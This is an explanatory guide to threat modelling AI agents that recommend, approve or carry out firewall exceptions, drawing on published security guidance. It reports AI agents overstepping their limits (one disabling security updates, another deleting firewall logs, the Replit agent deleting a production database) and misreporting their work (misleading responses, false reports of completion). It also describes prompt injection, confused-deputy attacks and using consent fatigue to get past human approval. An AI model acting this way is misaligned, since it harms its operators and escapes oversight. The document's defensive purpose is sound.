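# Threat modelling AI agents that recommend, approve or act inside a control environment

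## What it means for an AI agent to take part in a control environment

Organisations use controls such as permissions, approvals, checks and records to keep their own actions within set limits. Some now let AI agents recommend, approve or carry out the actions that those controls govern, so an agent's error can become an action the organisation has formally authorised. Threat modelling, a practice from software security, means working out in advance how a system could be harmed and what to do about it. For such an agent, it has to cover both attacks on the agent and mistakes the agent makes when nobody is attacking it.

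In a hypothetical company, the firewall, which decides what network traffic may pass, blocks all outside connections to the database servers. A project team asks for an exception so that a contractor can reach one server for two weeks to move old data. An AI agent reads the request, looks up the server in the company's inventory, checks the request against the written policy and recommends approval, with a short justification and a stated confidence of 95 per cent. A network engineer reads the summary and signs off. The inventory lists the server as a test machine, but another team moved customer payment records onto it last month, so the exception opens a path from the contractor's laptop to live payment data.

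This company is fictional and its figures are illustrative, but the products exist. According to Cisco's product documentation page *Example prompts and expected outcomes*, an administrator can ask an assistant in plain language for a temporary "Allow" rule, and the assistant recommends where to place it and records the business justification.

An AI agent here means a system built on a language model (a program trained on large amounts of text to produce likely continuations of it) that can use tools and take several steps towards a goal. The control environment means the permissions, approvals, checks and records that keep an organisation's actions within bounds. In the example, these include the firewall policy, the engineer's sign-off and the log of changes. Accountants use the term more narrowly. In the current internal control framework from the Committee of Sponsoring Organizations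 of the Treadway Commission (COSO), which dates from 2013, the control environment is one of five components. It consists of the standards, processes and structures on which internal control rests, such as ethical values, board oversight and lines of accountability. Under this framework, the engineer's sign-off belongs to a different component, control activities.

A threat model is a structured account of what a system protects, what can go wrong and how, and what the organisation does about it. *What is threat modeling?*, from the Threat Modeling Manifesto by a group of practitioners, reduces the work to four questions: what the team is working on, what could go wrong, how the team will respond, and whether the result is good enough. *Threat Modeling Project*, from the software security non-profit OWASP, defines a threat model as covering all the information that affects an application's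 security. When an agent is part of an approval chain, that information includes the records the agent reads and the habits of the engineer who signs off.

### Adviser, approver, executor

An agent can hold one of three roles. An adviser recommends, and a person decides. An approver makes the decision, and someone or something else carries it out. An executor makes the change.

Suppose the fictional company receives 400 exception requests a month and should refuse 50 of them. The agent makes 5 false approvals, meaning that it recommends approving 5 of the 50 requests the company should refuse. If the agent is an adviser and the engineers catch 3 of these, the other 2 go live. If it is an approver, all 5 go live, and the log records them as having passed the required check. If it is an executor, all 5 also go live, probably within seconds, which leaves little time for anyone to notice. An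 executor may also judge a request correctly but then open the wrong range of addresses, or fail to close the exception after two weeks.

An AI agent can do damage just by giving advice. The Verge's *A rogue AI led to a serious security incident at Meta* (2026) describes a Meta engineer who used an internal agent to analyse another employee's technical question on an internal forum. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, the agent gave an answer without permission and an employee acted on it. The advice was wrong, and employees gained access to company and user data they were not authorised to see, for almost two hours according to one article and over two hours according to the other. Meta gave the incident its second-highest severity rating and said that nobody had mishandled user data.

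Agents' roles also change over time. *Scale Network Security beyond Human Limits* (Ranjit, Ramkumar and Kumar, 2026), a product announcement from the firewall vendor Palo Alto Networks, describes agents that begin by preparing plans for a person to approve. Administrators can later let them carry out specific, well-understood tasks alone, while sensitive configuration changes still require approval. Roles can change unintentionally too. In *BackBox brings AI to network automation but keeps humans in control* (Dubie, 2026), the chief executive of BackBox, a network automation company, recalls a large service provider that realised it had effectively given an AI system enough access to start changing the network on its own. She sells a product that keeps people in charge, so she has an interest in telling this story, but the mistake is easy to make. A threat model should therefore record the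 role that the agent's access makes possible, as well as the role in the project plan.

### How a language model differs from a rule

Two pieces of guidance from 2026 are the natural starting points. COSO's *Achieving Effective Internal Control Over Generative AI (GenAI)* (2026), published in February, applies the five components and 17 principles of COSO's framework to eight types of use, from data extraction to chat-based assistance. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA, 2026) announced on 1 May, gives cyber-security guidance on agents. The Australian Signals Directorate's Australian Cyber Security Centre (ASD's ACSC) was the lead agency and wrote it with CISA, the US National Security Agency and the national cyber-security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom.

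COSO distinguishes generative AI from the rule-following software bots it had written about earlier. Those bots are deterministic, meaning the same input gives the same output. Generative AI is probabilistic and can be confidently wrong, so COSO wants controls to treat its outputs "as claims requiring validation, rather than as facts to accept by default".

In the firewall example, a scripted check might refuse every request that opens port 22, the usual channel for remote logins, to an outside address. An engineer can read the script, test it and expect the same answer tomorrow. A language model chooses each piece of its answer from a range of likely continuations, often with some randomness. ASD's ACSC and its partners warn that apparently identical prompts can lead an agent to different actions. They attribute this to variation in the surrounding text and live inputs as well as randomness,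 so turning the randomness down solves only part of the problem. An agent that makes the correct recommendation once on a test case might not do so again, so a tester needs to measure how often it is correct over many runs.

The script also ignores the free text in which the requester explains why the exception is necessary. The agent reads it, which is much of the reason for using an agent. But the operator's instructions, the company's policy and the requester's explanation all reach the model as text, and the model may not distinguish between them. This makes prompt injection possible, where someone without authority over the agent places text in its input and the agent follows that text as an instruction. The agencies give the example of a phishing email that covertly targets the agent monitoring the inbox and induces it to download malware.

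Finally, while a script changes when somebody edits it, an agent's behaviour can change because the vendor has updated the model or a colleague has reworded its instructions. In one of COSO's case examples, a legal team used a tool that extracts clauses from contracts. A vendor's update to the text-recognition component made the results worse. Quarterly monitoring detected the problem, and the team restored the earlier version within 24 hours. COSO therefore wants organisations to keep prompts and data connections under version history and formal approval, like any other system setting. In a threat model, a test result applies only to the version of the agent that was tested.

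A script cannot distinguish a sensible reason from a silly one, so rules are not always better than an agent. COSO advises asking first whether simpler automation would do, because if it would, generative AI only adds risk. Simpler automation would plainly do for the port 22 check. That leaves the agent with requests that need some reading and judgement, for which it is also hardest to write down the right answer in advance and check the agent against it.

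Whether someone validates an agent's output also affects which of the three roles the agent plays. In a passage on financial reporting, COSO distinguishes relying on an AI system from using it. Management relies on the system when it approves a posting on the AI output alone, but not when a control owner repeats the work, on all items or a sample, and documents the result. By this test, the engineer in the opening case relied on the agent, because she read its summary and looked nothing up. The agent was formally an adviser, but in effect it took the decision. COSO recommends separating AI assistance from the authoritative decision where the impact is significant, and a signature alone does not achieve that.

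### Five groups of risk

ASD's ACSC and its partners sort the risks of agents into five groups. Privilege risks come from giving an agent more access than its task requires. In the agencies' scenario, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to financial systems, email and contracts, and evaluates those permissions only once, at deployment. An attacker compromises a minor tool in the agent's workflow, inherits the agent's access, changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look legitimate because they attribute these actions to a trusted agent. Design and configuration risks come from how the organisation sets the agent up, for instance when the system checks a permission at start-up and never again. Behaviour risks come from how the agent pursues its goal. For example, an agent told to maximise uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts.

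Structural risks arise between connected agents and tools, for example when one agent invents an answer and the next accepts it as true. Accountability risks concern what happens after an error. If several agents each contributed a step to a wrong payment and the logs are fragmented, investigators may be unable to tell which step caused it.

The out-of-date inventory in the opening case does not clearly fit any one of these groups. It could be called a structural risk or a design flaw. The groups work better as a checklist than as a classification, and for a threat model, including a risk matters more than choosing its group. The scenarios are also hypothetical, and neither the agencies nor COSO measure how often such events happen.

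The agencies state plainly that organisations should use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. Opening a path through a firewall to a database is hard to describe as either. Vendors now invite companies to let agents do this, and a company that accepts should record in its threat model why it departed from the agencies' advice.

### Attack and failure without an attacker

Nobody meant any harm in the opening case. Suppose instead that an intruder takes over the contractor's account and writes in the request that the security team has confirmed the server is a test machine. The agent repeats the claim, the engineer signs, and the firewall gets the same rule. The agencies' guidance contains a similar pair of examples. In one, the uptime agent weakens security with no attacker present. In the other, a malicious insider asks a patching agent to install an update and clean up the firewall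 logs, and the agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it.

One threat model should cover both the intruder's false claim and the stale inventory. A security team working alone would probably list only the false claim, and an operations team only the stale inventory. Both can mislead the agent because it has no reliable way to establish what the server holds, and a check against live data would block both. A combined model also helps when a bad rule is discovered, because investigators may not know for some time whether anyone planted it.

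It should not give them the same likelihood, though. In the illustrative figures, the agent wrongly recommends approval for 5 of 50 bad requests, or 10 per cent. That is an average over ordinary staff who ask once, and it does not predict an attacker's success, because an intruder can reword a refused request and ask again. If each attempt independently had a 10 per cent chance of success, the probability of at least one favourable recommendation in ten attempts would be 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 per cent. Real attempts are not independent. The agent might refuse all ten for the same sound reason, or the intruder might learn from each refusal and succeed more often than the formula gives.

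### The insider comparison and its limits

Security teams already classify a person with legitimate access who does damage as an insider. *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (2026), which is about AI models in national security and other high-stakes work, argues that this existing category fits such models. In the definitions it draws on, an insider needs authorised access and must take actions that can do harm, "wittingly or unwittingly", so nobody has to settle whether a model intends anything. This makes the comparison useful, because an organisation can start from the precautions it already takes with staff who hold the same access.

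*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) extends the comparison to an "agentic insider threat" that arises from training, without an outside adversary. The agent learns a subtly wrong version of the organisation's goals, passes its tests and diverges from the intended goals only in deployment. The survey concludes that no evaluation before deployment can detect such an agent. This is true by definition, because the survey defines the threat as an agent that behaves correctly under evaluation, and it does not show how common such agents are.

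AI agents differ from human insiders in motive. Organisations can look for debts, grievances or divided loyalties among their staff, and can count on the fear of dismissal as a deterrent. An agent has no stable motive of that sort. The same model may refuse a request under one set of instructions and approve it under another, and no disciplinary procedure will deter it. The survey's wrongly trained agent would be more consistent, but it also would not show the personal warning signs that a colleague might notice.

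The comparison with a human reviewer also fails when an organisation runs several copies of an agent. Two engineers who review the same request bring different experience and blind spots, but two copies of one model share theirs, so a second copy's approval adds little. For this reason, COSO specifies independent models when it suggests using AI systems to cross-check each other. A flaw in the agent also affects every office that runs it, whereas a careless engineer affects only the requests she handles. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) makes a related point about attacks, that agents combine an insider's broad access with an outsider's capacity to act at scale.

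### Four failures to test for

Four failures need their own tests. The agent can be wrong and overconfident, stating 95 per cent confidence in a set of answers when far fewer than 95 per cent are right. Prompting can lead it to produce or accept an unsafe rationale, which is a plausible reason that makes an unsafe action look permitted. It can lack upstream context, meaning the facts, records and instructions that reach it from earlier steps, people or systems, as it did when the inventory left out the payment records. A bad recommendation can also become normal, for example when engineers accept the same wrong exception for contractors so often that they treat it as standard practice.

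## Map the agent's inputs, authority and possible unsafe outputs

Before a team can test for these four failures, it needs to know what the agent reads, what it can do and who acts on its output. The example is still the fictional company's firewall agent, but with a larger workload and new illustrative figures.

The agent now handles 2,000 requests for firewall exceptions a month, of which the company should refuse 100. It recommends approving all 1,900 sound requests and 20 of the 100 that should be refused. It is right 99 per cent of the time, but it still makes a false approval on one in five of the requests the company should refuse. A false approval that takes effect costs $5,000 on average, so with no human review the company loses $100,000 a month. Reviewing all 1,920 recommended approvals at $20 each would cost $38,400 a month, and the reviewers would be looking for one bad request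 in every 96.

The agent is still an adviser. Once the engineer signs its recommendation, a deployment script writes the rule to the firewall.

### Drawing the map

The map should start with a list of the decisions the agent influences, which usually include some that the project plan doesn't mention. The firewall agent's official task is to decide whether to recommend approval, but it also picks the inventory entry that matches the server in the request, chooses whether to escalate the case to the security team, suggests an end date and selects the facts for the engineer's summary. If it picks the wrong inventory entry, its later reasoning may be sound but apply to the wrong server. The list should also include the conditions on which the agent acts, which ASD's ACSC and its partners call triggers. An agent that starts as soon as a request arrives may finish before the company's security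 scan of the server does.

Next, trace every input back to the people and systems that can write to it.

| What the agent reads | Who can write to it | How it could mislead the agent |
|---|---|---|
| The requester's explanation | Anyone with an account, including contractors | A false claim, or text that the agent follows as an instruction |
| The server inventory | Every team that runs servers | An entry that nobody updated, or that somebody changed on purpose |
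| The firewall policy | The security team | An old version, or a clause that does not cover the case |
| Past decisions on similar requests | The engineers and the agent itself | An earlier false approval that looks like a precedent |
| The security scan | The scanning tool | A result that has not arrived yet |
| The agent's instructions and the descriptions of its tools | The company's platform team and outside vendors | A change that nobody at the company reviewed |

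The middle column matters because everyone listed there could attempt prompt injection as well as supply false facts. *LLM agents security duality* (Xu, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of agent security, calls the underlying weakness "instruction boundary collapse".

Tool descriptions are easy to overlook. An agent uses a short description of each tool, often supplied by a third party, to work out when and how to use it. Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) says that a compromised component can change an agent's behaviour through this text without altering any code. MAESTRO's *Threat Taxonomy*, an online playbook of threats to agents, notes that a supplier can also change the description after the customer has approved the tool. A review at the time of purchase would miss that change.

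The row for past decisions contains a feedback loop. The agent's recommendations enter the archive once an engineer signs them, and the agent later reads the archive for guidance. This input can therefore get worse without anyone outside the company touching it.

The list of tools and permissions should come from the live system, because a design document records only the intended setup. The firewall agent needs to read its inputs and write a recommendation into a ticket. But suppose it also needs to look up existing rules, and the firewall software's only account type for automated tools can change rules as well as read them. If the company gives the agent that account, the agent could act as an executor, even if it was meant only to recommend changes. The map should also record when the system checks each permission. In one scenario from the joint guidance, a customer support agent keeps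 relying on stored authorisation decisions after an attacker has compromised a scheduling component. The attacker can then use account functions that should have required a new check for every request.

Other systems, as well as the engineer, may rely on the agent's output. The deployment script copies the end date from the recommendation. A monitoring system might suppress alerts about traffic on any approved path, so a false approval would both open the path and suppress the alerts about it. These dependencies can grow without anyone planning them. In the joint guidance's procurement scenario, other agents gradually come to rely on the procurement agent's outputs and trust its actions. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a slide deck by a co-lead of OWASP's work on agents, shows how a single error could spread through such dependencies. A detection agent mistakes harmless traffic for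 a coordinated attack, other defence agents accept the alert, and together they shut down parts of the company's own network.

Finally, the map should mark where each output becomes an action. A recommended approval takes effect when the script writes the rule, so it can still be stopped after the engineer signs. A refusal takes effect as soon as the ticket closes. A missing escalation has no such moment, because nothing happens and nothing appears in the log. The description the engineer approves can also differ from the rule the firewall receives. Microsoft recommends generating the text a reviewer sees from the tool calls (the exact commands the agent is about to send) instead of from the agent's own description.

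### The confused deputy

A list of permissions shows what an agent can do, but not who can get the agent to do it. Security engineers call a trusted program a "confused deputy" when someone with fewer permissions misuses it to do something they could not do themselves.

In the procurement scenario, the attacker has no permission to change contracts or approve payments. The agent can do both, and carefully crafted requests lead it to do so for the attacker. Every access check succeeds because it tests only whether the agent may approve payments, not whether the party behind the request may. The patching agent that deletes firewall logs at an insider's request has the same flaw, since that insider is outside the privileged IT group.

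An agent can also gain the extra rights by accident. In an example from Sotiropoulos, a coding assistant holds a powerful GitHub access token, which leaks during a handover to another agent that should have fewer rights. An attacker sends this second agent a crafted request, and the agent uses the token to delete a private code repository or make it public. Microsoft describes a related problem in which a compromised agent claims permissions it does not have and a coordinating agent acts on the claim without verifying it.

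In the firewall company, the contractor has no right to change the firewall. If the agent's account can change it, the contractor might get a change made by persuading the agent. Removing the agent's write access prevents this, but the contractor can still get the change made if the engineer approves it without checking. For each tool, the map needs to show both what the agent may do with it and whose requests can trigger its use.

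### STRIDE and its extensions for agents

Once a team has a map, it can check it for threats. A familiar checklist for this is Microsoft's STRIDE, which stands for spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. Analysts apply the six categories to each part of a data-flow diagram, which shows where information enters a system, moves and is stored.

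For the firewall agent, spoofing includes an intruder using the contractor's account, and tampering includes someone editing the inventory to disguise a payment server. Repudiation means a person can deny an action because no record proves it, for instance if the log holds the engineer's signature but not the recommendation she saw. Information disclosure could occur if the agent explains a refusal in such detail that the requester learns which servers hold payment data. A flood of requests that delays urgent ones is a denial of service, and the confused deputy is a form of elevation of privilege.

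This is a good list, but it leaves out the outdated inventory, because nobody tampered with it. *Agentic AI Security* (Novack, 2025) proposes two more categories. "Lack of accountability" means that actions take place without anyone being clearly responsible for them. "Misunderstanding" means that a model reaches an undesirable assessment because it lacks context or because someone has interfered with it. The inventory case belongs under misunderstanding, but that category combines missing information with malicious interference, which a team would test for differently.

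Novack assigns 7 of 25 threats from OWASP's lists to the two new categories, so STRIDE's original six cover the other 18. He works for Aiceberg, which sells AI explainability products, and his count shows only how those threats divide between the categories, not how often each occurs. Still, it suggests that a team already using STRIDE can keep it and add to it.

Huang (2025), in *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework*, wants a larger change. He argues that STRIDE lacks the scope for poisoned training data, for the unpredictable behaviour of autonomous agents and for interactions between them. The first complaint seems overstated, since poisoning data is a kind of tampering, but the other two are fair. His alternative, MAESTRO, divides an agent system into seven layers:

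1. the foundation model
2. data operations
3. the software framework used to build the agent
4. deployment and infrastructure
5. evaluation and monitoring
6. security and compliance, which cuts across the other layers
7. the wider ecosystem of users, applications and other agents

The analyst divides the system into these layers and looks for threats within each layer, then for threats that cross between them. The analyst then ranks the threats by likelihood and impact, plans responses, and puts them in place while monitoring for new threats. In one of Huang's examples of a cross-layer threat, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure that runs an agent and plants false data in the agent's data store, which corrupts the next update of the model.

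At the firewall company, the outdated inventory is a data layer problem. If nobody measures how often the agent's recommendations are right, the evaluation layer also has a gap, and the error can continue for months. The security layer also applies because the agent is a security tool.

Sorting threats by component helps a team decide where to put a control. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* makes this case with two attacks that other taxonomies group under "adversarial inputs". One makes small mathematical changes to the model's input and calls for a defence in the model, while the other plants a document that corrupts the agent's memory and calls for a defence in the software that manages memory. A designer cannot tell from the label alone which defence to build. The survey also has seven layers, but unlike Huang's, they include separate ones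 for memory and tool use. A team can use either set, as long as it does so consistently.

MAESTRO lists many threats, most of which involve an attacker. A company with one agent and one firewall can skip many of them, such as the manipulation of ratings in an agent marketplace. It would still have to add the outdated inventory to the list, because MAESTRO's threats to the data layer are poisoning, theft, tampering and similar attacks.

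### Attack trees and attack-defence trees

An attack tree shows how an attacker could combine threats, which a list of threats does not. The analyst puts the attacker's goal at the root and works down to the steps that would achieve it. At an OR node, any one of the steps below is enough. At an AND node, the attacker needs all of them, and at a sequential AND node, the attacker must complete them in order. An attack-defence tree also shows the controls, each next to the step it makes harder.

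*Where Do LLM-based Systems Break?* (Nagaraja and Bahsi, 2026) builds such trees for a healthcare assistant based on a language model. It starts from a STRIDE analysis of the system's data-flow diagram, so the branches come from a systematic list as well as from the analyst's imagination. It splits each attack into preconditions, the foothold an attacker needs first, and execution, the attack itself. Impact belongs to the goal at the root. This separates controls that prevent the foothold from those that make the attack harder and those that limit the damage. For the firewall agent, these could be stronger logins, a check of the server's live data and a rule that opens only one port.

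Suppose an intruder wants to reach the payment records through an approved exception. The intruder needs an employee's or contractor's account, then a favourable recommendation, then the engineer's signature. The intruder can get the recommendation by making a false claim in the request or by altering the inventory. Assume, for illustration, that the intruder has a 10 per cent chance of getting an account, that the false claim then works 30 per cent of the time and the altered inventory 10 per cent, and that the engineer signs half of the resulting recommendations. If the intruder tries both routes and they succeed independently, the chance that at least one works is 1 − (0.7 × 0.9), or 37 per cent. The chance of completing the attack is 0.1 × 0.37 × 0.5, or about 1.9 per cent.

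A filter that blocks every false claim leaves the inventory route open, so the intruder's chance falls to 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.5, or 0.5 per cent. A check of the server's live data just before the script writes the rule might catch only nine bad exceptions in ten, but it would lower the chance further, to about 0.2 per cent, because it covers both routes. Nagaraja and Bahsi report a similar pattern in their case study, where different kinds of threat often converged on a few main paths and shared choke points. They analysed one modelled system, so other systems may differ.

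The numbers are the weak part of this analysis, because few companies could say how often an intruder's false claim would succeed. For each path, Nagaraja and Bahsi combine exploitability scores from the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams already use to rate software flaws. These scores help compare paths, but they are not probabilities. For language-model attacks with no catalogued vulnerability, Nagaraja and Bahsi base the scores on their own assumptions.

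An attack tree also requires an attacker. A team could put the loss at the root instead of an attacker's goal, as safety engineers do in a fault tree, and add "inventory out of date" as a branch, but it would have to think of that branch first.

### STPA and unsafe control actions

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a safety engineering method developed by Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. It treats accidents as failures of control, which can happen even when every component works as designed. A companion method, CAST, applies the same ideas to past incidents. ASD's ACSC and its partners include system-theoretic approaches in their advice on defending against future risks.

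The analyst first lists the losses to prevent, which for the firewall company include the exposure of payment data, then draws a diagram of who controls what and what feedback each controller receives. The agent's recommendations, escalations and end dates count as control actions because the engineer and the script act on them. The analyst then looks for unsafe control actions, meaning actions or failures to act that would lead to a loss in some circumstances.

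Unsafe outputs fall into four types. A controller can fail to give a command that the situation requires, or give a harmful command. It can give a command too early, too late or in the wrong order. It can also stop an action too soon or let it continue too long. For each type, the analyst asks what could cause it. The table gives possible explanations for the firewall agent, grouped under three common causes.

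| Unsafe control action | Wrong picture of the system | Missing feedback | Faulty decision rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent does not escalate a request that involves payment data | The inventory lists the server as a test machine | No alert reaches the agent when a team moves sensitive data | The agent escalates only if its stated confidence is below 80 per cent |
| The agent recommends a harmful approval | The agent has matched the request to the wrong server | The agent receives no reports of which past approvals caused harm | The agent treats one similar past approval as reason enough |
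| The agent recommends approval before the security scan ends | The agent reads an empty scan report as a clean one | The scanner sends no signal when it finishes | The agent has to answer within ten minutes, even if a scan is still running |
| A temporary exception stays open past its end date | The ticket says "closed" but the rule is still on the firewall | The removal job fails without an alert | Project teams can extend an exception without a new review |

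If the agent fails to escalate because the inventory is wrong, the company needs better data, but better data will not help much if the cause is the 80 per cent threshold. An agent that states 95 per cent confidence in its false approvals will never escalate them, even though the threshold is meant to catch such errors.

An accident can happen even when every component works correctly. For example, an unfinished vulnerability scan that has found nothing so far correctly returns an empty report, and the agent correctly finds no vulnerabilities in it. The fault is in the connection between the scanner and the agent, which doesn't distinguish "nothing found" from "not finished", so testing either component alone would not reveal it.

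An exception that was right when the engineer signed it can also become unsafe later. Suppose the server really is a test machine on Monday, when the engineer approves two weeks of access, and another team moves payment records onto it on Thursday. The path is now dangerous, even though the recommendation was correct and a test that compares the agent's answers with Monday's facts would score it as correct. The MAESTRO playbook includes a related threat, in which permissions change between the moment an agent checks them and the moment it acts. According to the playbook, the gap can be long when different parts of a process run at different times. For the firewall company, the remedy is to review open exceptions whenever a server's contents change.

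An analyst using STPA will not discover that the monitoring system suppresses alerts if that system is missing from the diagram. STPA does not estimate how likely each problem is. It also has no catalogue of attack techniques, so an analyst could write down "harmful approval" and never think of instructions hidden in a request as a cause.

The firewall company could reasonably go through the whole map with STRIDE plus Novack's two categories, draw an attack tree for the one or two most damaging attacks, and use STPA on the decisions to approve, escalate and set an end date. It would find the intruder's false claim with STRIDE, the best place to stop it with the tree, and the outdated inventory and unfinished scan with STPA. This plan is based on what each method is designed to find, because there is little evidence of how the methods perform on agents. Huang reports no trial comparing MAESTRO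 with older methods, and Nagaraja and Bahsi work through a single case.

### What the OWASP and Microsoft lists cover

Two published lists can help a team check its threat model for omissions. Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, present ten categories:

- agent goal hijack
- tool misuse
- identity and privilege abuse
- agentic supply chain vulnerabilities
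- unexpected code execution
- memory and context poisoning
- insecure inter-agent communication
- cascading failures
- human-agent trust exploitation
- rogue agents

Most of these involve an attacker, but not all. The example for rogue agents is an incident at Replit, a coding platform. According to Sotiropoulos, an agent there invented a maintenance task for itself, deleted a production database and then gave misleading responses about it.

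Microsoft's list of the ways AI agents can fail has gone through two versions. *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) describes how the company's red team, which attacks Microsoft's own AI systems, collected failures from its work and refined the list with colleagues and outside practitioners. The team used failure mode and effects analysis, an engineering method in which analysts list the ways a system can fail and the consequences of each, according to *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems Whitepaper*. The taxonomy separates security failures, such as a loss of confidentiality, from safety failures, which harm users or society. It also separates failures unique to agents from those already known in other AI systems.

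The 2026 update adds seven categories:

- agentic supply chain compromise
- goal hijacking
- inter-agent trust escalation
- visual attacks on agents that operate a computer screen
- session context contamination
- abuse of plugins and of the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools
- disclosure of the agent's capabilities or architecture

These come from a year of red-team exercises, so they have a firmer basis than speculation, but they are biased towards attacks because that is what red teams are hired to carry out. Six of the seven describe something an adversary does. The seventh, disclosure, can follow from an innocent question, but Microsoft includes it mainly because the details an agent reveals, such as what triggers a human review, help attackers.

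Neither list fully covers the first of the four failures, wrong and overconfident answers. OWASP's category of cascading failures covers what happens once a false signal spreads, and human-agent trust exploitation covers operators who approve harmful actions because the explanation sounds confident. A separate OWASP list for language models includes misinformation, or false but credible output. Microsoft counts hallucination, where a model makes up content, among the known failures that become more important in agents. None of these categories is about calibration, so a team could address them all without checking whether the agent is right 95 per cent of the time when it states 95 per cent confidence.

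Both lists cover unsafe rationales better. In Microsoft's goal hijacking, instructions that look like part of the legitimate task redirect the agent's final goal, and OWASP's first category is similar. Neither fits exactly, because an agent that accepts a false statement about a test server still pursues its original goal, but for a bad reason. Sotiropoulos gives a closer example of trust exploitation. An assistant reports that a supplier payment is safe because it has verified the policy requirements, but a false entry in its memory influenced the check. A finance worker then approves the fraudulent payment.

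Neither list covers missing upstream context. OWASP's memory and context poisoning and Microsoft's session context contamination concern false information that an adversary supplies, not an inventory entry that nobody updated. Xu and colleagues include failures without an attacker, such as poor maintenance of context and poor decisions, but they attribute these to flaws within the agent. The firewall agent read the inventory correctly, but the inventory was already wrong. Novack's "misunderstanding" fits this case best of the schemes discussed here.

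The closest match for normalised bad recommendations is the bypassing of human approval, which was already in Microsoft's first taxonomy. Microsoft reports that its red teams exploited this failure more consistently than any other, though it publishes no counts. One technique was consent fatigue, in which reviewers face so many approval prompts that they stop examining them. The OWASP threats in the MAESTRO playbook also include overwhelmed reviewers and excessive trust in AI output. These explain why an engineer might sign one bad recommendation, but not how that signature becomes a precedent for the next.

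Microsoft's red teams also used a series of small steps, none of which clearly needed review, although the combined result did. This could happen at the firewall company without an attacker. For example, an engineer might approve two weeks of contractor access, a colleague might extend it to a month because the first exception caused no trouble, and the agent might then start recommending a month as the usual period.

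## Measure wrong and overconfident recommendations

The firewall agent can approve something it shouldn't, and it can be overconfident in its recommendations. An agent that carries out work can also report a task as done when it isn't, such as by telling the engineer it has removed an expired exception while the rule is still on the firewall.

A team should count these failures separately, because any one can occur without the others. An agent that is right 70 per cent of the time and states 70 per cent confidence makes many errors, but it isn't overconfident, and a company can plan for those errors. A false report of completion may come with no confidence figure, and the team will find it only by checking the firewall.

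### Calibration and expected calibration error

Calibration is how closely stated confidence matches the share of answers that are right. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) explains it with an example from the statistician A. P. Dawid (1982). When a well-calibrated weather forecaster gives a 30 per cent chance of rain, it rains about 30 per cent of the time, and the same holds for every other percentage.

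A common measure of how far a system falls short of this is the expected calibration error (ECE). The tester sorts the answers into groups, or bins, by stated confidence. For each bin, the tester takes the difference between the average stated confidence and the share of answers that are right, ignoring the sign. The ECE is the average of these differences, weighted by the number of answers in each bin:

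ECE = Σ (answers in bin ÷ all answers) × |share right in bin − average confidence in bin|

Suppose the firewall agent states 99.9 per cent confidence in each of its 1,920 recommended approvals, and 1,900 of them, about 99.0 per cent, are right. All the answers fall into one bin, so the ECE is a little over 0.009, which looks excellent. But 99.9 per cent confidence implies about 2 errors, and there are 20. The ECE is small because it compares the agent's confidence with its accuracy, and both are close to 100 per cent. The company's losses depend on the share of approvals that are wrong, which is about ten times what the agent's confidence implies.

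The average can also hide a group of requests on which the agent does badly. Suppose 1,820 of the approvals are routine, with 2 wrong, and the other 100 concern servers that recently changed hands, with 18 wrong. The agent states 99.9 per cent confidence on all of them, so they all fall in the same bin and the ECE is the same as before. Yet the agent is right on only 82 per cent of the approvals for servers that changed hands. A team should therefore calculate the gap for each type of request as well as overall.

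Even perfect calibration might not help the engineer. If the company replaced every 99.9 with 99.0, the ECE would fall almost to zero, but she still wouldn't know which 20 approvals are wrong. AUROC measures how well confidence scores separate right answers from wrong ones. It is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. A company that wants to send only doubtful cases to a person needs a high AUROC as well as a low ECE.

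### When approving without review pays

Let p be the probability that a recommended approval is right. Without review, the expected loss on each approval is (1 − p) × $5,000. Review costs $20 and would prevent the whole loss if the reviewers were perfect. Skipping review therefore saves money only if (1 − p) × $5,000 is less than $20, which means p must be above 1 − 20/5,000, or 99.6 per cent.

The agent's stated confidence of 99.9 per cent passes this test, but the true figure of about 99.0 per cent fails it. At the stated figure, the company would expect to lose $5 on each unreviewed approval. Each month, it would expect to lose $9,600 and save $38,400 in review costs. In fact it would lose about $52 on each approval, or $100,000 a month, so an error of less than one percentage point in the confidence figure makes a net loss look like a saving.

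If the errors are concentrated in the 100 requests about servers that changed hands, reviewing only those is cheaper than reviewing everything. An unreviewed approval costs $900 on average in that group and about $5.50 in the routine group. Reviewing the 100 requests costs $2,000 and prevents $90,000 of losses, while the 2 routine errors still cost $10,000. The total is $12,000 a month, compared with $38,400 for reviewing everything. The team would have to find this group by checking outcomes, because the agent's confidence was 99.9 per cent throughout.

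Reviewers miss some bad requests. If they catch a share c of them, the threshold becomes 1 − 20/(5,000 × c), so reviewers who catch half lower it to 99.2 per cent. At the agent's true error rate, review saves money if reviewers catch more than about 38 per cent of bad requests, and the company would have to measure how many they catch. The cost of an error matters at least as much. If a false approval on a server with payment data costs $50,000, the threshold for those servers is 99.96 per cent with perfect review. A single threshold would therefore be too strict for some requests and too lax for others.

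Establishing that an agent is above such a threshold takes a lot of checking. If the true error rate is about 1 per cent, a random sample of 100 approvals has a 35 per cent chance of containing no errors. To show with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 0.4 per cent of approvals are wrong, the team would have to check about 750 of them and find no errors, since 0.996⁷⁵⁰ is about 5 per cent. Each check has to use evidence other than the agent's summary, or the checker may repeat the agent's error.

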